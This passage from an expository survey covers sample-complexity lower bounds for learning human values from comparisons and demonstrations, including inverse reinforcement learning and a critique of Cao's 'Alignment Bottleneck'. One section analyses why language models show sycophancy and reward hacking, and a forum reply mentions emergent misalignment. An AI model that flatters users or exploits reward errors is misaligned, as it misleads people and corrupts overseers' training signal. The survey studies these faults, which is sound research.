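up to logarithmic factors. The first term, d/n, is the limit without privacy. For the rest, Cho and Sun use a version of Le Cam's method for private algorithms. Their two targets agree on every prompt except a rare one, for which the best answers differ. Only the few records with that prompt can separate the targets, and privacy restricts how much a few records can change the output. More consistent raters would not remove this restriction, because it applies to the learner.

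Cho and Sun also give a method that adds noise while learning the reward and then derives the policy without using the data again. Its regret is at most on the order of d/n + d/(n²b²), which matches the lower bound once n exceeds d/b. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a regret of ε takes the larger of d/ε and √(d/ε)/b labels. For d = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner needs 100,000 labels without privacy. Privacy at b = 0.01 does not increase this number, but b = 0.001 raises it to about 316,000. Privacy affects the lower bound only when b is below about 1/d.

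Because of the constants, privacy can increase regret more than these rates suggest. At b = 1, the privacy term in the upper bound should become smaller than the other term after a single label. But in Cho and Sun's simulations with seven features and 1,000 comparisons, relaxing privacy from b = 1 to b = 2 still cut their method's average regret from about 0.043 to 0.020.

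## What can be proved about inferring values from behaviour?

People also reveal their values through their behaviour, without being asked. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of recovering a reward function from observed actions. The person, called the expert or demonstrator, moves through a series of states, and each action determines the probabilities of the next state. These transition probabilities make up the environment, and the learner may have full, partial or no information about them.

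The environment matters because an action reveals a preference only in comparison with its alternatives. Suppose the writing assistant notices that its user always sends drafts to Ann for comments and never to Ben. The user probably wants frankness if Ben's comments would have been gentler than Ann's, but probably wants gentleness if they would have been franker. The assistant knows exactly what the user does, but it cannot interpret the choice without knowing what Ben would have written.

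### A Fano bound with only one expert policy

*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) uses Fano's inequality to prove that, in an environment with S states (n in the paper), a learner needs on the order of S log S observed steps to find a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal.

Komanduru and Honorio's hard cases have two actions. Action 1 leads to every state with probability 1/S, and action 2 shifts these probabilities slightly, differently in each case. To choose the shifts, they use a spherical code, a set of points on a sphere with at least a given angle between any two. Joining neighbouring points produces a solid with flat faces, and each face forms a cone with the centre of the sphere. Each cone defines one hard case. Its sides fix the transition probabilities of action 2, and the matching reward points through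 the middle of its face. A reward makes action 1 the better choice in every state of a given case only if it points into that case's cone. The cones do not overlap, so a learner that finds such a reward has also identified the case, and Fano's inequality limits how often a learner can identify the case.

The construction also needs a separability condition. The absolute values of the rewards must add up to 1, and in every state, the expected long-run value of the next state must be at least β higher under action 1 than under action 2. This excludes the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal.

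The S log S result uses the simplest spherical code, whose S equally spaced points give only S hard cases. Identifying one of them takes ln S nats of information. The factor S appears because probabilities cannot be negative, which keeps the shifts small and limits each observed step to at most about 3.4/S nats. With 100 states, every method fails at least half the time on these cases if it has data from 47 steps or fewer. This bound is modest because 47 steps is less than one per state.

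For a fixed β, the bound becomes a constant times log S/(S²β²). Komanduru and Honorio compared it with simulations of five IRL methods in a problem with seven states, seven actions and β of about 0.0032. Their formula gives a bound of about 370 steps for this problem. All five methods succeeded less than half the time when the number of samples was below or near the bound, and improved only when it was well above. These results agree with the theorem but add little support, since they cover only five methods.

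A bigger limitation is that the expert takes action 1 in every state of every hard case, and the transition probabilities of action 1 are the same in all of them. A recording of the expert therefore looks the same in all S cases, however long it is. The learner can only distinguish the cases using steps on which somebody tries action 2, so the theorem measures how hard it is to learn the environment. If the learner already knew the transition probabilities, it could find a suitable reward without any samples by solving a set of linear inequalities.

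### Two inequalities and a perfect expert

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask the learner for all of them. The target is the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function with values between −1 and 1 that makes the expert's policy optimal. The learner may query any state and action. With probability at least 1 − δ, every reward in the true set must lie within ε of one in the estimated set, and the reverse. For a task with H steps, S states and A actions, the expected number of queries is at least

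(H³SA/(1024ε²)) × (½ ln(1/δ) + S/5).

This holds when the transition probabilities can change from step to step. If they cannot, H²/512 replaces H³/1024.

The two terms in the second bracket come from different inequalities. The ln(1/δ) term comes from the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, under which the two error probabilities of any test between distributions P and Q sum to at least ½e^(−D(P‖Q)). To keep both below δ, the learner needs a divergence of about ln(1/δ). The S/5 term comes from Fano's inequality, applied to a packing whose size grows exponentially with the number of states. Fano's inequality cannot produce the ln(1/δ) term, because the information it requires hardly changes when δ falls from 1% to one in a million.

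As in Komanduru and Honorio's proof, the hard cases differ only in the environment. In the Bretagnolle-Huber part, every action but one leads to either of two states with equal probability. The remaining action slightly favours the first state, and the learner must find it. In the Fano part, the expert's action leads to many states with equal probability, and each of the other actions makes half of those states slightly more likely and half slightly less. The expert plays the same action in both parts, and the theorem assumes the learner knows this policy from the start.

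With 10 states, 2 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the lower bound is about 12,600 queries. Metelli and colleagues also prove that querying everything equally often is enough, and that the number of queries this requires matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In this example, their guarantee requires about 3.6 billion queries.

An appendix fixes the environment and makes the expert's policy the unknown. Here the expert may choose at random between equally good actions, but takes each action it uses with probability at least π_min. The learner must discover whether the expert sometimes takes a second action in some state, since that would show the two actions to be equally good. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, this takes at least

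(SH/8) × ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − π_min))

queries. For 10 states, 12 steps, π_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 4,500. If the expert never randomises, 120 queries are enough, one for each state and step. The difficulty is rarity, as with answers that the starting policy almost never gives, and not human error, because this expert never takes a worse action.

Learners often cannot query any state they like. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, study one learner that has a fixed set of recorded episodes and another that can explore while the expert labels each state it reaches. They measure error by how much the estimated rewards change the value of policies, averaged over the states those policies visit. To succeed with probability 2/3, the learner needs at least a constant times the following number of episodes.

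| Setting | Lower bound | Sufficient, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded episodes | H²SC min(S, A)/ε² | H⁴S²C/ε² |
| Exploration | H³SA min(S, A)/ε² | H⁴S²A/ε² |

C is large when the recordings poorly cover what the policy under evaluation does. Both lower bounds hold even if the expert always takes the same action in a given state and step. In the guarantees, the amount of data needed to learn which actions the expert uses grows only as 1/ε, so here too the 1/ε² comes from learning the environment.

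### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

A bound on human noise would instead use a fixed environment that the learner knows, and vary only the reward. It would also need an expert who makes mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) partly does this. Its lower bound has one part for an optimal expert and another for less capable ones, but it still relies on the optimal expert.

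The usual model of a noisily rational demonstrator extends the BTL rule to long-run values, so that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/σ),

where Q(s, a) is the reward for the action plus the expected value of what follows. The rule is exactly optimal for someone who values reward plus σ times the entropy of their own choices.

When the environment is known, the information in a demonstration is easy to bound. The probability of a demonstration is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under every candidate reward, so they cancel when we compare two candidates. The KL divergence between the two distributions over demonstrations is therefore the sum, over the steps, of the expected divergence between the action probabilities. With two actions, the logistic bound applies to each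 step as it did to each BTL answer. The earlier packings and Fano's inequality then apply with steps in place of answers.

Suppose the assistant watches its user edit drafts to learn whether the user prefers brief or detailed text. Each draft has 20 sentences, and the user's choice to keep or cut a sentence matches their preference 60% of the time. One draft then carries at most 20 × 0.029 = 0.58 bits about the preference. As with comparisons at this error rate, identifying the preference with 95% reliability takes about 65 choices, so the assistant needs four drafts.

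Published lower bounds for this kind of demonstrator are recent. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves one for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, in a known environment. After n demonstrations, the squared error of the estimated weights is at least of order 1/n, even if the learner only has to distinguish targets close to the true one. A standard method matches this rate up to logarithmic factors when actions have deterministic outcomes and the demonstrator follows the model. Earlier IRL results guaranteed only a rate of 1/√n for the related loss that these methods minimise.

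The 1/n rate depends on how they measure error. Each direction in the space of weights counts in proportion to how strongly it affects the demonstrations, much as the comparison graph weighted errors in Shah and colleagues' bound for scores. An error in a direction that does not affect behaviour adds nothing to the total, so a small total does not mean that every weight is accurate.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower bound for learning from one long record of behaviour instead of separate demonstrations. In their model, every reward that fits the behaviour is the sum of σ ln P(a in s) and a part that behaviour cannot determine. Their bound holds the second part fixed and applies only to the first. As under BTL, the learner must know the noise level σ. When several people demonstrate, their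 noise levels may differ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a standard method that assigns each person a noise level before fitting the shared reward.

A method designed for a perfect expert can get worse with more data if the person makes mistakes, because it treats every observed action as optimal. If someone accidentally picks a bad action on 1% of visits to a state, there is a 99.3% chance that the action appears at least once in 500 visits. Once it appears, the method rates it exactly as good as the best action.

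### Would complex values take billions of demonstrations?

The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that people's values are learnable only because evolution compressed human motivation into a few simple channels. Its author calculates that learning values with 1,000 independent dimensions would take at least 20 billion demonstrations, about 200 times as many as for ten dimensions. The author is confident in the direction of this argument but not in the numbers.

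The calculation uses a theorem from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 work on apprenticeship learning, in which a learner tries to perform as well as an expert in a known environment. The reward is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1, and future rewards shrink by a factor γ per step. Abbeel and Ng prove that it suffices to have

m ≥ (2k/(ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations for the learner's total reward to be within ε of the expert's, with probability 1 − δ. With k = 1,000, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 21 billion. That is an upper bound on the number a learner needs, so it cannot show that fewer would fail.

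Fewer demonstrations are enough. The factor k comes from combining the errors in the k estimated feature totals into one Euclidean distance. But Abbeel and Ng also assume that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the error in value is at most the largest error in any feature total. The learner can estimate every total to within ε/2 and choose the policy whose largest deviation from the estimates is as small as possible. The expert's policy deviates by at most ε/2, so the learner's does too, and its true totals are within ε of the expert's. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, this takes only (2/(ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k/δ) demonstrations.

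The post also describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance. At γ = 0.99, the total reward can reach 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so ε = 0.1 is a 0.1% tolerance, and a 10% tolerance would be ε = 10.

| Number of demonstrations that is enough | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng's condition, ε = 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Largest feature error, ε = 0.1 | 12 million | 21 million |
| Largest feature error, ε = 10 | 1,200 | 2,100 |

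The claim that 1,000 features require 20 billion demonstrations is false in the setting where its own formula applies. The advantage of having few features also shrinks from a factor of 177 to 1.8.

The calculation assumes that the learner already knows the features and the environment. The learner only has to match the expert in that environment, without finding the expert's weights, so the result does not show that complex values are easy to learn. Genuine lower bounds grow with dimension. When people compare pairs of answers, the 0.25√(d/n) bound on regret implies that reducing regret to 0.1 takes at least 6,250 comparisons with 1,000 kinds of prompt, and at least 63 with ten. This supports the direction of the post's argument, but with numbers in the thousands.

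The post's other reasons are empirical. Its author suggests that inconsistency in human values is a sign of lossy compression, and cites work in which a few directions inside a language model account for most of the effect of preference training. In one cited result, four components reproduce nearly the full effect but cover only about 15% of the variance, so the result does not show that most of the variation is low-dimensional. The author also proposes a test. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of people's choices should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons.

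One reply adds that researchers studying emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, often find that one or a few directions control it. Another commenter objects that a model probably also has a single direction for "elephant", yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction is useful only because the model already knows what elephants are. This objection also applies to k in Abbeel and Ng's formula, because k counts the weights on features that the learner can already compute and leaves out what it takes to learn those features. The same commenter doubts that a simple reward system in the brain would make values simple, because people also learn their values from a lifetime of complicated experience. The author replies that the claim concerns only the brain's architecture, and that each dimension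 could still need a long description.

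## Is there an error that more labels cannot remove?

Most of the lower bounds so far shrink as labels accumulate. The exceptions came from missing evidence, such as an answer that raters never see. In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Wenjun Cao, an independent researcher, makes the stronger claim that human judgement has a limited capacity, which leaves an error that extra labels alone cannot remove.

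The public record of *The Alignment Bottleneck* lists only one version, posted on 19 September 2025, and no journal or conference publication. Nobody seems to have published a reply to it. However, the proof of the lower bound is short and uses only Fano's inequality and the data processing inequality.

### From values to judgement to answer

Cao models feedback as a chain, U → H → Y. U is the target, what someone really wants. H (not entropy here) is the internal judgement they form about it, and Y is the answer they give. The learner sees Y and the context S, such as the prompt and the two comments offered, but never H.

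Both steps can lose information. In a given context, cognitive capacity is the most mutual information that the judgement can carry about the target, and articulation capacity is the most that the answer can carry about the judgement. By the data processing inequality, the answer cannot carry more information about the target than the smaller of these two capacities. Cao averages this smaller capacity over contexts to get C.

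This limit can be loose. Suppose a user is equally likely to want frank or gentle criticism, misjudges their own wishes one time in ten, and then misreports their judgement one time in ten. Each step alone preserves 0.531 bits, so C is 0.531. Together, the two errors flip the answer with probability 0.18, leaving 0.320 bits. The lower bound on error remains valid, because overstating the information can only lower it.

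C also differs from the channel capacity used so far because Cao computes it for one given distribution of targets instead of maximising over all distributions. It therefore depends on how common each target is. Cao expects cognitive capacity to be the smaller of the two in most cases, citing evidence that people simplify a problem before they reason about it. Cao leaves measuring the capacities to future work.

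### The theorem

The proof applies Fano's inequality to a packing in which every candidate target comes with an action that suits it. Cao calls this a separable codebook. It contains M pairs (u_i, a_i), and for some ε and Δ:

- action a_i has a loss of at most ε if the target is u_i
- action a_i has a loss of at least ε + Δ if the target is any other u_j.

A learner may choose an action outside the codebook, so Cao adds an assumption called the loss–index link. It requires a rule that assigns every possible action to one of the M targets, such that the action has a loss of at least ε + Δ under every other target. This rule replaces the step that rounds an estimate to the nearest candidate. If the learner's action is to name a value system and the loss is 0–1, the rule returns that system, with ε = 0 and Δ = 1. Cao notes that other losses require checking the assumption for each task.

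Now draw the target at random from the M candidates. By the usual Fano argument, every method has

risk ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + log 2)/log M),

or at least zero if the right side is negative.

The number of labels, m, does not appear in this formula. Cao concludes that if M and C stay fixed, "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound". Rearranging the formula shows how much capacity a learner needs to reach a risk of r:

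C ≥ (1 − r/(ε + Δ)) log M − log 2.

With M = 1,024 value systems, 0–1 loss and a 10% error, the feedback channel must carry at least 8 bits per answer. Cao treats log M as a measure of how complex people's values are, and infers that AI systems serving people with many different values need proportionally better feedback channels from them.

But m is missing because Cao defines the risk for a learner that receives one answer, Y, about its target. Whether more labels would help depends on what they are about.

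### Three ways to add labels

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely value systems, each defined by ten yes/no traits, so identifying one takes 10 bits. Each answer carries 2 bits. The loss is 0 if the learner identifies the right system and 1 otherwise.

The labels might each have a new target. A thousand users answer one question each, their value systems have nothing to do with one another, and the assistant must identify the next user's system from that user's single answer. The earlier answers are independent of the new target, so they carry no information about it. The new answer carries 2 bits, and Fano's inequality gives a minimum error of

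1 − (2 + 1)/10 = 0.7

for every m. This is the setting in which Cao proves the theorem. The paper assumes that each sample has its own independently drawn target, and that both steps of the chain operate independently from one sample to the next.

If we know only that the answer carries 2 bits, no lower bound on the error can be much higher than 0.7. Suppose a user names their own system 28.6% of the time and otherwise names one of the other 1,023 at random. Their answer carries 2 bits, and a learner that accepts it is wrong 71.4% of the time. If the 2 bits instead come from a noiseless choice among four options, the learner can be right for at most four of the 1,024 systems, so its error is at least 99.6%.

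Things change if one user with a fixed target gives m answers, each with its own independent noise. The chain rule for mutual information, which Arumugam and Van Roy also use, splits the total into one term per answer:

I(U; Y1, …, Ym) = Σ I(U; Yi | Y1, …, Yi−1).

The earlier answers can only reduce the uncertainty about Yi. For someone who already knew the target, they would make no difference to it, because the noise is independent. Each term is therefore at most I(U; Yi), which is 2 bits, and m answers carry at most 2m bits. The minimum error becomes

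1 − (2m + 1)/10,

which is 0.1 at m = 4 and negative at m = 5. Five noiseless four-way answers, each settling two traits, do identify the system exactly.

A lower bound that falls to zero does not in general prove that the error can fall to zero too, but here it can, even with noisy answers. Suppose each answer concerns one trait and is wrong with probability 0.2, so it carries 0.278 bits. With this value, Cao's formula gives a minimum error of 87%. But an assistant that asks about each trait 15 times, for 150 questions in all, and takes the majority answer has an error of about 4%. More questions would bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

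A third possibility is that the user forms a judgement once and bases every answer on it. The chain is then U → H → (Y1, …, Ym), and data processing gives

I(U; Y1, …, Ym) ≤ I(U; H).

If the judgement carries 2 bits about the target, all the answers together carry at most 2 bits, so the error is at least 0.7 for every m. More labels reveal the judgement more precisely, but they cannot reveal anything it leaves out. For example, the user may only ever have thought about whether they want comments to be frank or gentle and brief or detailed, and may answer questions about the other eight traits based on those two. A learner who knew this judgement perfectly would still have to choose among 256 systems, and would be wrong 99.6% of the time.

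| Labels | Minimum error, new target for each label | Minimum error, one target and independent answers | Minimum error, one fixed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | none | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | none | 0.7 |

The permanent error under a fixed judgement is smaller if partly correct answers get credit. If the loss is the share of traits the learner gets wrong, the rate-distortion function, which is the least information that allows a given expected loss, is 10 × (1 − h(share wrong)) bits. A judgement that carries 2 bits therefore leaves at least 24% of the traits wrong on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A judgement that reveals two traits exactly and nothing about the others leaves 40% wrong.

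Which traits the judgement omits also matters. Arumugam and Van Roy describe an environment with many parts, in which the rewards of the nth part never exceed 1/n, so an agent can behave competently after learning only the first few. Values may have a similar structure. If each of the ten traits matters half as much as the one before, a judgement that includes only the first two leaves about 12% of the total weight wrong.

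### Which arrangement is closest to real feedback?

In RLHF, developers fit one reward model to labels from many raters and prompts. The theorem's setting has a new target for each label, so it describes RLHF poorly, where all the labels are about the same target. It fits better when a product gets one answer from each user and must adapt to that user. Even then, data from earlier users can help, because people's values overlap. If half of all users share one value system, a learner that discovers this can always guess that system and be wrong only half the time. That error rate is below 0.7, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that all 1,024 systems are equally common.

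For ordinary noise, RLHF is closer to independent answers about one target. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, starts from much the same idea as Cao, that people have little attention to spare for each comparison. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal the reward gap multiplied by an attention level β, plus a default tendency such as a liking for familiar formats. To find out whether the gap is +δ or −δ, a learner needs on the order of

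1/(β²δ²)

labels. Without a default tendency, the logistic bound limits each label's divergence to (2βδ)²/8 = β²δ²/2 nats, which explains this rate. Cutting attention to a tenth multiplies the number of labels by 100, but the error still falls as labels accumulate, unless β is zero.

In two other results, the error also falls as the number of labels grows. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) assumes that a comparison provides about 1 to 2 bits. It predicts that the number of comparisons needed grows linearly with the gap in capacity between the AI and the human, and only logarithmically with the accuracy required. A gap of 10 bits would take five comparisons, plus some for accuracy. This formula is only a prediction for RLHF, and it depends on an assumption about how a gap in capacity limits what each side can represent. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding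 to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that if the reward is a weighted sum of features and the data cover those features well enough, the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks as 1/√n.

A fixed judgement better describes people who remember their first verdict and repeat it, or raters who all apply the same written instructions. If the target is what a company wants from its model, and the raters follow its instructions without adding anything of their own, no number of labels can reveal a wish that the instructions leave out. But the limit in that case would rarely be as low as 2 bits. English carries about 1 bit per character, so a 3,000-character page of instructions could hold up to 3,000 bits.

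Most raters probably fall somewhere between these arrangements, since a new question can prompt a new thought. In Cao's chain, the judgement depends on the context, which changes with each question. Different raters may also leave out different things. If K raters share a target, and each independently forms one fixed judgement carrying 2 bits about it, all their answers together carry at most 2K bits. The Fano bound then vanishes with five raters, but stays at 0.7 with one rater even after a million labels. Extra raters help much less if they all overlook the same things.

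In Xing's model, the error that more labels cannot remove comes from not knowing how much attention raters paid, not from low capacity. Even without default tendencies, raters' choices reveal only the product of attention and reward gap. A 52% preference might reflect a tiny difference that raters examined carefully or a large one that they barely noticed. Xing concludes that choices alone can never separate these cases, because both produce the same answers. Similarly, *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) shows that when feedback is wrong in some share of contexts, an error remains until the learner can direct its questions to those contexts.

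### Does the paired upper bound help?

Cao pairs the lower bound with an upper bound and calls the pair an Alignment Performance Interval. The upper bound is a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which limits how much worse a learner can do on new data than on its training data.

Before seeing any data, we choose a distribution Q over the learner's possible parameter settings. Training on m labels replaces it with another distribution, P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

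average risk ≤ average training loss + √((D(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

Here D(P‖Q) is the KL divergence, in nats, and measures how far training has moved the learner from its starting point. A learner that has hardly moved has had little opportunity to fit chance patterns in the sample, so its training loss is a reliable estimate of its risk.

Cao adds a bound on D(P‖Q) based on the capacity C of the human channel. Averaged over datasets, this divergence equals the mutual information between the dataset and the learned parameters, plus a penalty for a badly chosen Q. Part of the mutual information is about the m targets behind the labels, and this part is at most mC plus whatever the contexts alone reveal. The rest is about the particular sample, such as its noise. The average divergence is therefore at most mC plus several nonnegative terms.

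When mC goes into the formula, m cancels:

√(mC/(2m)) = √(C/2).

When C is 2 bits, or 1.386 nats, this is 0.83, whether there are ten labels or ten billion. It also increases with C, so the guarantee gets looser as human answers become more informative. At 2.89 bits it reaches 1, the largest possible loss, so the guarantee rules nothing out. This happens because mC limits how much information the learner could take from the data, and the formula counts all of that information as possible overfitting.

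The limit on the divergence also holds only on average. To get a bound that holds with high probability, Cao uses Markov's inequality, which divides the limit by the permitted chance of failure, η. The capacity term becomes √(C/(2η)). When the capacity C is 2 bits, this term is below 1 only if η is more than 69%.

PAC-Bayes bounds in general do not have this problem. Suppose the learner chooses among 1,024 parameter settings and Q gives them equal probability. Then D(P‖Q) cannot exceed ln 1,024 = 6.93 nats, however many labels there are. At δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.22 after 100 labels and 0.07 after 1,000. Cao's guarantee does not improve with m because Cao replaces the actual divergence with an upper limit that grows in proportion to m.

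It is also difficult to make the upper and lower bounds apply to the same risk. The lower bound concerns the true loss, measured against a target the learner never sees, while the PAC-Bayes bound needs a loss the learner can compute from answers. Cao connects them with a "canonical observable loss", the expected true loss of an action given the answer and the context. To compute it, the learner must already know how probable each target is after each answer. A learner with that knowledge could pick the best action for every answer without any training. Cao also offers a version that assumes the true loss is at most α times some other observable loss, plus β. The constant β then stays in the guarantee for any number of labels.

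For the 1,024 value systems, the interval gives no useful upper limit. Under the canonical loss, the training loss on each answer is at least the smallest expected loss achievable from that answer. The average of this smallest loss over answers is the Bayes risk, which is at least 0.7 by the lower bound. Adding the capacity term gives an upper bound of at least 1.53, but the risk cannot exceed 1.

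### A better packing for rankings

The strength of the lower bound depends on the codebook. For rankings, Cao measures loss by the share of pairs in the wrong order and puts every possible ranking in the codebook. Two rankings that differ only by swapping two neighbours disagree on a single pair, so Δ is 1 divided by the number of pairs. Ten items make 45 pairs, so the bound can never exceed 1/45, or about 0.022, even if the answers carry no information. If the answers carry 2 bits, the bound is 0.019, whereas a random order gets half the pairs wrong on average.

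The packing that kept all 2^d sign patterns for the trait strengths had the same weakness, and the same remedies work here. One is to pick and delete, as in the Varshamov-Gilbert construction, so that any two candidates differ on at least nine pairs. Each pick removes at most 16,599 of the 3,628,800 rankings, so at least 219 candidates result. A wrong index now costs at least five pairs, and the bound at 2 bits rises to

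(5/45) × (1 − 3/log₂ 219) = 0.068.

The distance-based version of Fano's inequality gives an even stronger bound. If we accept any guess with at most nine wrong pairs, one guess covers 30,239 rankings, about 1 in 120 of the total. The chance of getting ten or more pairs wrong is at least 1 − 3/log₂ 120 = 0.57, so the expected share of wrong pairs is at least 0.126. This is more than six times the value from Cao's codebook.

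The difference is much greater for longer lists. With 100 items, using all rankings as the codebook gives a bound of at most 1/4,950, or about 0.02%. By Hoeffding's inequality, fewer than one ranking in 11,000 agrees with a given ranking on at least three quarters of the pairs. The distance-based argument therefore gives a minimum of about 19% wrong pairs at 2 bits.

A better packing does not change how information accumulates. If the answers are independent and concern one fixed ranking of ten items, these bounds all vanish by the eleventh answer, because 22 bits are enough to specify any such ranking.

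### Sycophancy and reward hacking

Cao also suggests that limited capacity may help to explain why language models show sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (earning high scores by exploiting errors in the reward). The information a learner takes from its data is partly about the targets and partly about the particular sample, and capacity limits the part about the targets. Cao argues that once a learner has absorbed all the target information that capacity allows, further optimisation can only fit regularities of the channel, such as raters' habits.

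The split into two parts and the limit on the first are proved, but the order of events is not. The mathematics does not require a learner to absorb the information about targets before it starts to fit raters' habits, and the same split holds at any capacity. If raters pick the more flattering of two comments 90% of the time, a reward model can learn this habit from a few dozen labels, long before it has absorbed all the information about what they really want. The residual part also includes random slips, which would not produce a consistent fault such as flattery. Cao cautiously describes the mechanism as "consistent with" reports of these faults.

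Reward hacking also has explanations that do not involve capacity. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the gap between training on the true reward and training on an imperfect substitute grows as the reward errors get larger and as the KL penalty on moving away from the starting policy gets weaker.

In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, the only error is a score of 1.1 for one worthless comment, but the loss from that same error depends on the penalty strength λ. Suppose the starting policy gives each comment equal probability. At λ = 0.5, training on the wrong score instead of the correct one lowers the average true reward by less than 0.0001, because neither policy moves far from the starting policy. The loss is 0.69 at λ = 0.1 and 0.88 at λ = 0.05.

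Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, proves that with a large space of tasks and a finite number of samples, reward hacking is inevitable somewhere, because some rare states in which mistakes are very harmful will get too few samples. More labels can reduce this kind of error if they cover those states, so Nayebi recommends concentrating human oversight on the parts of the task space that matter most for safety instead of spreading it evenly.

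## What if the feedback is biased or fits several value systems?

More labels reduce error only if different targets produce different answers. Suppose that every frank comment the writing assistant shows is also longer than the gentle one beside it. A user who likes frankness and a user who likes length then pick the same comments with the same probabilities. The KL divergence between their answers is zero for one question and still zero for n questions, and so is the total variation distance. Le Cam's two-target bound becomes

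R* ≥ Φ(ε/2) × ½(1 − 0) = ½Φ(ε/2),

and n has dropped out. If the assistant must say which kind of user it has, no method can guarantee an error below 1/2.

Random noise at a known rate does not have this effect. If noise flips one answer in five, every answer still adds to the divergence, and a majority vote over 15 answers is wrong only 0.4% of the time.

### Rewards that no data can separate

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of several kinds. Whether this ambiguity causes harm depends on what the learner does with the reward, and it is harmless if all the remaining rewards lead to the same decision.

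Potential shaping is a harmless case. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′, where γ < 1 is the factor by which future rewards shrink. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the additions sum to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

because everything after Φ(s₀) cancels. All paths from the same start gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy does not change. If people compare whole paths from one starting state and follow the BTL model with a known noise scale, this is nearly all that their answers leave open. The only other gap is the reward for steps that can never occur.

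Perfectly consistent comparisons leave more about the user's values undetermined, because they reveal only an order. Suppose a user always ranks an excellent comment above a decent one and a decent one above a useless one. An excellent comment is worth 1, a useless one 0, and a decent one either 0.9 or 0.1. The assistant can write a decent comment, or try a risky style that produces an excellent comment half the time and a useless one otherwise, for an average value of 0.5. If it writes the decent comment with probability a, its regret is 0.4(1 − a) when a decent comment is worth 0.9 and 0.4a when it is worth 0.1. The larger of the two is at least 0.2, however many comments the user has ranked.

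Demonstrations leave an ambiguity that becomes harmful when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. A noisily rational demonstrator responds only to the average reward, so a reward of 1 for each outcome fits the behaviour as well as 10 for A and −8 for B. The difference does not matter until the learner moves to an environment where the action always leads to B. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, the expected reward of an action under the learned function could take any value. This particular ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the current state and the action, and not on the state the action leads to.

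### Values and errors that explain the same behaviour

All these results assume that the learner knows how the person errs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour, and it contains all the person's biases. The learner sees all of the behaviour π = p(R) and must recover R.

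A learner cannot identify the reward from behavior alone, because every reward fits. For any policy π and reward R, a planner that produces π regardless of the reward can be paired with R to explain all the behavior. In a less extreme case, a user picks the frank comment 80% of the time. This user may want frankness and err on 20% of questions, or want gentleness and err on 80%. In the earlier example, a person who always says the opposite of what they mean supplies a full bit per answer, but only to a learner who knows about the habit.

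Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the learner adopts, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. In the choice between frank and gentle, tossing a coin gives exactly half the largest possible regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue in two steps that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object.

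1. Take the shortest pair (p, R) that fits. Running p on R gives π, and a little more code turns π into a degenerate pair. One such pair is "do π whatever the reward is" with a reward of zero everywhere. Another is "take the action with the highest immediate reward" with a reward of 1 for whatever π does. These pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest possible one.
2. A pair that people would find reasonable must also specify which actions are mistakes, and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay for goods. A reasonable planner has to say by how much, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such a pair is longer than the degenerate ones.

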